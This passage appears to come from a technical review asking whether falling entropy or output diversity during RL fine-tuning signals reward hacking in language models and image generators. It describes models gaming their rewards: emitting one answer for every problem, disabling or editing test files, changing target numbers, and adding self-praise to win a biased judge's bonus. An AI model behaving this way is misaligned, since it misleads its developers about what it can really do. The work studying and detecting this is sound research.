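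Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Llama's advantage in diversity disappeared when only answers with sound reasoning were counted. The labels were correct, so this was overfitting rather than an exploit of a faulty reward. But training reward rose much more than ability did, and monitoring raw diversity would have been misleading.

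### When the collapse is the exploit

Some training methods don't require known correct answers. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every rollout that agrees with it gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative average token entropy as the reward, which reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain of every token. A fall in entropy is then a rise in the proxy reward, so it can't serve as an independent warning of reward hacking.

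Majority voting also favours certainty. If a share p of outputs gives the most common answer, and training fully optimises agreement with that answer under a KL penalty of strength β, the share becomes

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / [p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1 and a starting share of 40%, three rounds of this would raise the share to 64%, 83% and 93%. Real updates raise it by less in each round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, and that the result is reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

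A model can also get full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. This happened when Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as quickly as it did with correct labels. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final performance reached with correct labels. Accuracy then collapsed as the model's reward for agreeing with itself and its divergence from the original model both rose sharply.

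After the collapse, the model wrote a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Token entropy was very high, although the final answers had lost nearly all their variety. Embedding distances based on the full text would probably have remained high too, but comparing final answers across problems would have revealed the collapse. This failure is an extreme form of the template collapse described in *RAGEN-2*.

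In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) followed this up by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. With each reward, performance rose and then fell. They tuned the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

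The form of the failure depended on the reward. Rewarding an output's total probability led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Under majority voting, performance declined more gradually, and entropy fell faster than with correct labels. By contrast, Shafayat and colleagues' run produced random strings, so token entropy does not consistently rise or fall during hacking, even with the same type of reward.

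Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern on science questions, where majority voting improved Qwen2.5-3B temporarily, but training collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved under majority voting, and a reward for confidence led to collapse in every setting.

He, Zuo and colleagues also compared runs that hacked with runs that did not. They trained the same model with the same majority-vote reward for 600 steps, but varied the number of training problems. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model hacked its reward with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, the model hacked its reward in every run on 512 problems and in none on 32.

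The model trained on 32 problems quickly began giving the same answer to a problem in nearly all its rollouts, but it continued to do well when checked against the correct answers. Nearly all groups then had zero reward variance, so reward spread collapsed in this run without hacking. Low spread could not distinguish this run from one in which the model had stopped trying to solve the problems.

Small datasets also make it harder to tell what counts as reward hacking. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of its most common answers were correct, yet agreement among its answers kept rising. Judged by those problems, this was reward hacking. But the model's accuracy improved on two separate benchmarks, possibly because greater confidence helped on problems where its most common answer was right.

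In a comparison by He, Zuo and colleagues, base models started with higher entropy than versions that had gone through further supervised training, but collapsed sooner. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to failure by step 200.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effects of dataset size and starting entropy. In Ding's model, N problems each have two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference on problem i is

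zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ is specific to the problem, v is a bias shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of that bias. Positive values favour plus. With a majority vote among three samples, preferences change on average as follows:

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the probability of plus, η is the step size, and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. The first term strengthens the answer each problem already favours. It shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes all problems toward the same answer, and its strength does not depend on N.

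If half of the problems favour plus and half favour minus, their pushes on the shared bias cancel out. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, which grows while p is between about 21% and 79% and shrinks once p is closer to 0% or 100%. With many problems, p takes longer to approach 0% or 100% on each one, so the shared bias has more time to dominate.

Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

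N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial strength of preference, and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, which corresponds to 62% confidence, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. The similarity to He, Zuo and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence of the chosen λ. More useful is the prediction that models with less initial confidence collapse on smaller datasets. Near the critical number, chance decided the outcome early, while the problems were still undecided.

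Ding then trained a small network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared bias, and it collapsed again when Ding added one back. Predictions made from the network before training were less successful. They matched the outcome in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk, partly because the connections between problems changed during training.

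In another experiment, Ding added a reward for using both answers equally often across a batch. The network kept its answers balanced, but its accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a different pattern, unrelated to the sums. A monitor that compared final answers across problems would have caught the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' run, but it would have missed this failure because the answers were still mixed.

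*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a method that monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. More simply, Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their training problems, with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best.

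## Diversity collapse in image generators trained with rewards

Unlike a mathematics problem with only one correct answer, a prompt such as "a cat on a sofa" allows many good pictures, so a generator that draws the same cat every time is less useful, even if each picture is excellent. Fine-tuning on rewards often makes image generators less diverse, sometimes with no measured loss of quality. Four studies document a fall in diversity, in quality or in both, but none shows which falls first.

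### How GRPO trains an image generator

Most of these experiments use flow models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. A partly noisy image is a mixture of a clean image x₀ and pure noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network learns to predict the velocity, the direction in which this mixture moves as t increases. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to t = 0. Diffusion models, an older family, also work by removing noise.

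In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues used ten such steps to generate each image during training and 40 to generate each image with the finished model. They add randomness along the path, so each step is a draw from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network's prediction. The optimiser can therefore calculate how probable a step was, as it does for a token of text. The scorer rates only the finished image, so all ten steps share that image's advantage within its group of 24. At each step, the KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the current and original models predict.

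### Why the best policy draws a single image

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses this to work out the distribution an image generator would reach if training were fully optimized. Suppose two images are equally likely in the original model and score 1.0 and 0.9. The second image ends up 37% as likely as the first with β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times less likely with β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the image with the highest reward. A distribution concentrated on one point is called a Dirac delta, hence the paper's title.

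The proof assumes that one image has the highest reward. If several images tie for the highest reward, the optimum keeps all of them in their original proportions. Ties are rare under PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, because its scores vary continuously. They are common under GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The optimum under GenEval could therefore remain varied, although training may not reach it.

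The same paper notes that the KL penalty acts only on images the current model generates, so once the model stops producing some kind of image, the penalty does nothing to bring that kind back.

### Quality and diversity can fall separately

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without a KL penalty, on three rewards: GenEval, PickScore, and the accuracy of written text in the image. They then rated images that the finished models generated from a separate set of prompts, using scorers not used in training. DeQA rates distortions and damaged textures, the aesthetic score rates attractiveness, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward predict human preferences.

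| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
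| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval halved ImageReward and lowered DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77. Training on text accuracy caused similar but smaller drops. In both cases the proxy reward rose while every independent score fell, which is reward hacking even by the strict definition.

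Training on PickScore without the penalty raised all four independent scores but produced the nearly identical pictures described earlier. Liu and colleagues show this collapse in sample images but do not measure it. They suggest that quality held up because PickScore overlaps with the scorers used for evaluation. If so, those scorers may also miss the same flaws, and a real decline in quality could have gone unmeasured. This is a serious possibility because Hong and colleagues found that the HPS scorer was barely better than chance at spotting defects.

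With the penalty, the models reached nearly the same reward as without it and kept their quality, but training took longer. Stopping an unpenalised run at the first sign of trouble would therefore have yielded less reward than a penalised run could reach safely.

These runs don't establish the reverse case, in which quality falls but diversity does not, because Liu and colleagues did not measure diversity. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, measured both in a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, which they trained with five methods. They used two measures of diversity, one of which is the average cosine distance between embeddings of images for the same prompt. By that measure, two of their results show the losses coming apart:

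- **Less diversity, better scores.** A method called TreeGRPO, trained on PickScore, lowered diversity from 0.214 to 0.176. ImageReward rose from 1.12 to 1.58, and HPS rose from 0.310 to 0.369.
- **More diversity, worse scores.** GARDO, trained on GenEval, raised diversity from 0.211 to 0.238. HPS fell from 0.301 to 0.289, and ImageReward and PickScore also fell slightly.

The second result is weaker evidence because the drops in diversity are small and the study reports only one value per method. TreeGRPO also lost about as much diversity on GenEval as on PickScore, even though many images can tie for the top GenEval score. The number of images that can tie for the top score is evidently a poor predictor of how much diversity a real run will lose.

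Across the five methods, models with more diverse outputs also tended to have higher quality. When the reward was GenEval or text accuracy, ranking the finished models by diversity gave the same order as ranking them by PickScore. With ImageReward the agreement was weaker, with rank correlations of 0.7 and 0.3. However, five methods are a small sample, they differ in several ways, and comparing finished models can't show whether diversity or quality changed first.

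Li and colleagues' other measure of diversity shows how hard it is to choose an alarm threshold. It is the average logarithm of the distance between images in a compressed image code, and they treat negative values as a sign of collapse. But the original FLUX model already scored between −0.03 and −0.06, so an alarm set at zero would have gone off before training began. A drop from the starting value would be a more sensible trigger.

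### Diversity over the course of training

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* follows diversity during training more closely. It fine-tunes two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, with either PickScore or HPS as the reward. It evaluates every model on the same 40 prompts, with 40 images per prompt and the same random seeds. In plots of the images' DreamSim embeddings at successive stages of GRPO training, the embeddings cover a steadily smaller area.

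By the end of training, GRPO had lowered DreamSim diversity by 40 to 49% across the four combinations of generator and reward. With a KL penalty, diversity still fell by 38 to 44%. The penalty may have had so little effect because its weight β was only 0.001, a tenth of the value that Liu and colleagues used with PickScore.

The study also reports recall, the share of the original model's images that resemble something the fine-tuned model produces. On PickScore, GRPO reduced recall from 1 to 0.20 in the older generator and to 0.07 in the newer one. These more dramatic figures may overstate the loss of diversity, because recall also falls when a model changes its style without becoming less varied. For example, CADS, a sampling method that involves no fine-tuning, raised DreamSim diversity above the original level, but its recall was only 0.66 on the older generator.

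The paper's reward–diversity curves plot the reward of successive checkpoints against their diversity. They compare ordinary GRPO with the paper's own method, DRIFT, which makes three changes:

1. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones.
2. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt.
3. It gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

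At the same reward, DRIFT keeps more diversity. With the older generator and PickScore, it finished with a diversity of 0.57 and a normalised reward of 0.92, while GRPO finished with a diversity of 0.38 and a normalised reward of 0.59. The same diversity can therefore go with very different rewards, depending on the method, so someone monitoring training could not tell from a diversity reading how strongly training had optimised the reward.

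These curves also don't show whether DRIFT hacks its reward more or less than GRPO does. The reward on the axis is the one used to train the model, so a score of 0.92 could mean better images or more thorough exploitation of PickScore. The paper also reports the Fréchet Inception Distance, but computes it against images from the original model, so it measures how far the images have moved from the original ones, not whether they got better or worse.

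DRIFT's first change complicates the use of reward variance to monitor diversity. Groups of similar images had lower reward variance than groups of dissimilar ones, but training on the similar groups preserved 9 to 31% more diversity at the same reward. DRIFT caps the bonus because noisy, low-quality images can look very unlike the rest of their group and earn a large one. Without a cap, a model could hack its reward in a way that raises measured diversity.

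### Checks against unseen rewards

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods for fine-tuning image generators solve the same regression problem, in which the network learns to match the original model's prediction plus a push towards higher expected reward. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate this push and how strongly they apply it at each stage of noise removal. Using this analysis, Lee and colleagues redesigned an existing method and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97, with about a fifth of the earlier method's estimated training compute.

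They then tested the model for reward hacking with two scorers that were not used to train it. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 0.289 to 0.316. PickScore improved at first but declined late in training and ended at 22.28, below the original model's 22.67.

Lee and colleagues take the CLIPScore result as evidence that the GenEval gain was not due to hacking. But CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, which is close to what GenEval already rewards, so it is a weak check on how good the images look. The decline in PickScore fits mild hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while an independent score falls. Lee and colleagues argue that PickScore fell because GenEval rewards simple, unambiguous images that its detector recognises easily, whereas PickScore also reflects aesthetics. They acknowledge that their redesigns do not eliminate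 reward hacking.

### Which comes first

The turning point in that PickScore curve is the closest thing in these studies to a dated hacking onset in an image generator. To see whether diversity had already fallen, one would need a diversity curve from the same run. Lee and colleagues measured DreamSim diversity only in other runs, which they trained on HPS, and plotted it against reward instead of training steps. The other studies have similar gaps:

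| Study | Diversity | Independent quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sample images only | Tracked during a GenEval run with the KL penalty, where they hardly changed |
| *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | Plotted over training | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Plotted against reward, in HPS runs | PickScore plotted over training, in a GenEval run |
| Li and colleagues | Finished models | Finished models |

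None of the four shows whether diversity fell before quality. A plot of diversity against reward gives a rough timeline, since reward usually rises during training, but a matching curve for a score not used in training would also be needed. The checkpoints would also have to be close together. Lee and colleagues evaluated their GenEval model only every 60 epochs in a run of up to 420, which could miss a short lead time.

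The missing experiment seems to require little extra work. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* already generates images at successive checkpoints to measure their diversity. Scoring the same images with DeQA or ImageReward would produce both curves from one run.

### When diversity loss is hacking by definition

Even with both curves, the answer would depend on how hacking is defined. Like Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues apply the term to a loss of diversity, as well as to the amplification of unreliable rewards. Lee and colleagues include diversity in their checks for hacking. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* distinguishes hacking from diversity collapse. It defines hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward without truly doing the task, and argues that diversity collapse is inherent in RL fine-tuning, so a better reward alone would not prevent it.

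There is a reasonable case for the broad definition. These scorers rate each image separately, so 24 identical pictures can all receive top marks. If the designers wanted variety, the proxy reward omits part of the true reward, and a model that sacrifices variety for a higher score exploits that omission. It makes sense to count this as a failure when judging a finished generator.

However, the broad definition makes testing an alarm circular. Suppose a study defines the onset of hacking as a 30% fall in diversity and sets its alarm at a 10% fall. The alarm could never come after onset, whatever the reward model's flaws, and the lead time would depend only on how quickly the fall grew from 10% to 30%.

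The choice of definition also affects whether an alarm in an actual run counts as correct. In Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a penalty, a diversity alarm would have been correct under the broad definition but false under one that requires independent quality scores to fall, because all four scores rose.

Li and colleagues' remedy shows why the two problems need separate names. They blame hacking on the goal of maximising expected reward, and instead train the model to match a target distribution. Within a group, each image's target share q is proportional to exp(kR), where R is its reward and k sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. If p is the image's current share of the group's probability, its advantage is

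A = log q − log p

If two images earn the same reward but the model makes one nine times as likely as the other, GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. This rule instead gives the common image −0.59 and the rare one +1.61, so training makes the two equally likely again.

The rule does not correct a flawed reward. With k = 5, an exploit that scores 1 still gets 12 times the target share of an honest image that scores 0.5. Li and colleagues accept that their target can be no better than the reward model behind it. Their GenEval model did end with a higher PickScore than the original (22.90 against 22.30) and higher diversity, so the method may help with both problems in practice. But that is an empirical finding about two separate quantities, and the broad definition would have hidden it.

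A fair test of the diversity hypothesis therefore has to define the onset of hacking without using any measure of diversity. For image generators, onset could be defined as the first lasting fall in human ratings of individual images, or in a score such as DeQA that is meant to detect visible damage. Using another preference model would be riskier, because it may reward the same flaws as the one used to train the generator.

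## What diversity does in runs where hacking onset is known

Researchers have dated the onset of reward hacking in hundreds of runs without using any measure of diversity. Most of these runs involved coding problems or tasks scored by AI judges. No published coding study seems to plot entropy or output diversity against the hacking rate step by step. The closest substitute is an image-generation study, in which reward variance gave no sign of the onset that people had identified. There is also a set of mathematics runs, but their "hacking" is only a gap between training and test performance.

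### How studies date onset

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment with a deliberate flaw. One AI judge gives a clean reward by scoring each answer against a written rubric. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and training maximises the sum of the two.

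Their onset criterion requires the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward to reach a threshold, and the exploit to appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. They smooth both measures over five steps and try 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15 to 30%. They take the onset to be the step that the most pairs give, or the earliest such step in a tie. The earliest and latest steps given by any pair form an interval around it.

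Other criteria are simpler. Deng and colleagues put onset at the point where half of the rollouts hack. Lyu and colleagues test the model every ten steps and measure the share of answers that use a given exploit, are wrong, and still pass the judge. They put onset at the first of two consecutive tests where this share is at least five percentage points above its starting value. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts a model as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, or once its rate of correct answers falls below half the original model's.

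One could also wait for the true reward to fall. If the scorer accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are hacks, correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. Moya and colleagues show that this falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. Hacks then go from 4% to 18% of all answers, but correct answers also rise, from 36% to 42%, so by this criterion hacking has not begun. Two of Moya and colleagues' simulations started with the same acceptance rate and hacked share, but correctness soon declined in one and kept rising with the reward in the other.

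### One alarm, five lead times

An invented run shows how much the choice matters. An exploit that always passes and is always wrong spreads along an S-shaped curve, reaching 12% of outputs at step 80, 27% at step 90 and 50% at step 100. Over the same 20 steps, the share of honest attempts that are correct rises steadily from 40% to 50%. A fall in output diversity sets off an alarm at step 90.

| Criterion | Onset | Alarm at step 90 |
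|---|---|---|
| Exploit up five points at two tests in a row | 80 | 10 steps late |
| CHERRL's joint criterion, scaled to a reward of 1 | 84 (interval 84–89) | 6 steps late |
| Exploits outnumber correct answers | 93 | 3 steps early |
| True reward five points below its peak | 95 | 5 steps early |
| Half of rollouts hack | 100 | 10 steps early |

Every row describes the same run, and only the criterion for onset differs. A study that reports a lead time of ten steps may therefore only have chosen a late criterion. Late criteria are still useful to a developer who cares more about stopping a run before hacking dominates than about catching the first few cases. But anyone claiming that diversity *predicts* hacking should use the earliest criterion that the noise allows, since by step 90 the exploit already accounts for more than a quarter of the outputs.

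The same problem arises in real runs. In one CHERRL run, the 12 threshold pairs gave hacking onsets ranging from step 301 to step 443. A fall in diversity at step 350 would have come 49 steps after the earliest onset and 93 steps before the latest.

### Onsets under a biased judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of health questions. In separate runs on each dataset, they added a reward bonus for specific words, a blessing-like tone, self-praise or a fixed format. The model hacked the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not hack the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, probably because those features are rare in answers to such prompts.

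The odds ratio for each feature compares how often it appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower value means it was more common in poor answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
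| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Features associated with good answers took over sooner. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, though with only six runs this is suggestive at best. Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that this happens because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, while a feature typical of poor answers has to compete with the good answers.

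This spread of onsets can make any diversity alarm's lead time misleading. Cui and colleagues' healthy runs lost most of their entropy early. If the CHERRL runs did the same, entropy would have been falling when the tone exploit took hold at step 68, and already low for hundreds of steps when self-praise took hold at step 478. An entropy alarm would then seem to have almost no lead time in one run and a very long one in the other, even if entropy had no connection with either exploit.

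Exploits also spread at very different speeds. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so a monitor that samples outputs every 20 steps could miss most of the rise. The format exploit on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. This may be because the format was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

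A larger bonus also makes the measured onset earlier, and part of this effect may come from the onset criterion. In the format runs, the exploit reached a 30% share at about step 311 whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, but the measured onset moved from step 316 with the smallest bonus to step 262 with the largest. The reward gap is the bonus multiplied by the share of answers that earn it, so the gap reaches a fixed threshold with fewer exploits when the bonus is larger. In the HealthBench runs with rewarded words, a larger bonus did make the exploit spread faster. The exploit reached a 20% share at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest.

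Testing only the finished models could have missed some of the hacking. The model trained with the tone bonus scored 43.2 on HealthBench, slightly above the original model's 42.8. The exploit's harm to the score is visible only in comparison with a run without any bonus, which reached 47.4. A criterion that flags hacking only when the true reward drops below its starting level would have missed this model.

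### Onsets in coding runs

To try to predict onset before training, Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3, using 33 combinations of settings such as problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts. How often a model hacked before any RL was not enough to predict onset. One starting model that hacked more often took much longer to reach the 50% threshold than another that hacked less.

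Repeating a run with identical settings also gave different onsets. For each of eight combinations, the researchers made ten runs with the larger model and repeatedly split them into two halves. The median onset of one half differed from that of the other by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% when the problems that the original model hacked most often came last in training. A lead time measured in one run could easily be smaller than this variation, so testing whether the alarm precedes onset requires several runs per setting, with both times measured in each run.

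Lyu and colleagues found a much tighter link between the starting model and onset. To predict the first exploit, they had multiplied the rate at which the model produced an exploit by the rate at which it was accepted. The time to onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to this product, so with twice as many rewarded exploits per step, hacking began in about half the time. Each exploit that took hold had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by onset.

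The two results may be compatible. Lyu and colleagues included the judge's acceptance rate and kept most training settings fixed. Their criterion also detects an exploit soon after the model starts to use it regularly, while Deng and colleagues' threshold also depends on how fast the exploit spreads. Starting conditions would matter more for Lyu and colleagues' criterion because it is met earlier.

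Several settings that changed when hacking began in Deng and colleagues' runs also change diversity measures directly. Larger groups could make hacking start earlier, but they are also less likely to have zero reward variance. Across these runs, having more groups with mixed rewards might therefore be associated with earlier hacking, the opposite of what the diversity hypothesis would predict.

The order of problems also affects both hacking onset and diversity. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. The switch to hard problems also changes the spread of rewards and often entropy, so unless diversity is measured on a fixed set of test prompts, the curriculum could produce the whole relationship between diversity and onset.

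Deng and colleagues predicted hacking onset with a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack, or anything else on each problem. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median onsets with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of estimating them from five real runs. The simulator doesn't measure how varied the honest solutions are. Such variety could still matter, but a diversity measure would have to improve on this forecast to be worth adding.

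### The diversity curves that are missing

Neither CHERRL's appendices nor those of Deng and colleagues include a plot of entropy or output diversity, but both groups recorded much of the data needed to make one. For CHERRL, Wang, Hao and colleagues kept the prompts, answers and scores from each step, which they used to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. Deng and colleagues recorded the text, reward and label of every rollout, over 19 million in all, and plan to release the data.

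One could calculate reward spread, embedding distance and the number of strategies at each step from records like these. Token entropy is harder because it also requires the model's probabilities, but someone with the saved models could recompute it.

CHERRL is the better starting point for testing specificity because its developers also trained a model on each dataset without any bonus, whereas all of Deng and colleagues' runs had a loophole. Those runs are better suited to measuring lead times because they include ten repetitions of many settings. Some of them may never reach the 50% threshold, and Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset in such cases. An analysis of lead time would have to treat these runs separately, because otherwise an alarm in a run without hacking would look like an exceptionally early warning.

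### Diversity before and after hacking

A few studies compare diversity and hacking at the start or end of training. They can show that the two are related, but give little information about timing.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. The model can cheat because it can edit both its solution file and the test file, while an exact check of the arithmetic gives the true reward. Of eight models trained with RL alone, only two learned to hack. After supervised training on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks, several of the others began hacking within 100 steps of RL. As hacking emerged, the true reward fell in some models and levelled off in others, so a criterion based on a fall would miss the models where it levelled off.

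Khalifa and colleagues report "mode collapse around the hacking strategy" in a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen those examples. It hacked in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely token, but in only 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL alone hacked at nearly equal rates, 60.7% and 60.0%, which they interpret as a sign of more varied outputs.

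The figures do not clearly support that reading. If the larger model had put nearly all its probability on one response, sampling should have changed its behaviour very little. The breakdown of exploits is more informative and shows narrow behaviour in both models. Practically all of the larger model's hacks disabled the tests, and all of the smaller model's changed the target number.

In circuit design, *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest diversity under the two reward schemes that had shown hacking. Models trained with these schemes often produced only one distinct circuit per trial. The study treats this repetition as direct evidence of the hacking, so the result is not an independent test of whether diversity loss and hacking occur together. The study also compares finished models, so it does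 not show whether the repetition began before the exploit or was the exploit itself.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) looks at the start of training instead. It compares three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on preferences with a different penalty for departing from the original, then trained with RL against a learned reward on grade-school mathematics. The version with the strongest penalty started RL with lower entropy, was prone to faster hacking, and lost more entropy afterwards. This is the best evidence here that low entropy can precede hacking, but the penalty changed more than entropy. The study's explanation is that the low-entropy model's answers were unlike those the reward model was trained on, which made the reward less reliable. If so, the unfamiliar answers caused the faster hacking, and a fall in entropy during an ordinary run need not have the same effect.

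### Entropy and reward spread in the same runs

In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a full set of curves. They trained Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each model, they used groups of 4 and 16 rollouts and two random seeds. At every step they logged reward spread, the share of zero-variance groups, token entropy and the KL divergence from the original model.

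Their test for hacking compares progress on training problems with progress on separate ones. They fit a curve to each reward, estimate its starting value R₀ and plateau R∞, and calculate how much of the distance the model has covered:

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

If u rises faster on the training problems than on the separate ones, they call this a sign of reward hacking. They also compare how fast the two rewards approach their plateaus, and consider a ratio of the two rates near 1 healthy.

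Nemotron and DeepSeek-7B, which used groups of four, showed this sign. The Qwen model with groups of 16 was the healthiest, with a ratio near 1 for the middle 80% of training. Entropy fell in every run, but least in the Qwen model. DeepSeek-7B showed the strongest concentration. Its KL divergence rose the most as its entropy fell, and a substantial share of its groups ended up with zero variance.

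That pattern is only weak evidence for the diversity hypothesis. Among three models, the healthiest would also lose the least entropy a third of the time by chance. The Qwen model also differed from the others before training began, because its developers had already trained it on a stronger model's reasoning. That alone may explain why it generalised better and changed less.

More seriously, nobody identified an exploit in these runs. The reward compared final answers with the correct ones in both training and testing. A model that does better on its training problems than on new ones has a generalisation gap, which can come from memorising answers or from slower progress on unfamiliar problems.

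Results on other benchmarks cast further doubt on the label. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 40.3% after training with groups of four, the setting with the supposed sign of hacking, but only to 30.8% with groups of 16. The sign itself may be partly an effect of curve fitting. Ghosh and colleagues tested the models only every 100 steps, and with groups of four their curves explained about 55 to 69% of the variation in test reward. The estimated plateaus, and therefore the values of u, are uncertain.

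Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a fall in entropy is comparatively harmless after the reward has levelled off, but they call a fall before that point "the dangerous case". The danger they describe is to their mathematical model of training, which assumes that average reward alone summarises the state of the policy, so this is not the precedence claim. They did not test whether early entropy loss leads to hacking or even to a larger generalisation gap. In Cui and colleagues' runs, early entropy loss coincided with rising accuracy on separate problems.

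In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on RL fine-tuning with few GPUs, Verma (2026) treats entropy collapse and a reward that rises while test results fall as separate problems. For entropy collapse, Verma's troubleshooting guide recommends checking entropy, reward spread and answer length. For the reward problem, it recommends inspecting the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

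### A human-dated onset in an image generator

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of a spread measure with an independently identified hacking onset. The study trained image generators on several rewards at once. Human experts examined images from successive stages of training and judged that hacking of one reward, the preference scorer HPS, began at step 200. The study then checked whether simpler statistics would have revealed the hacking, using 50 images per prompt at each stage.

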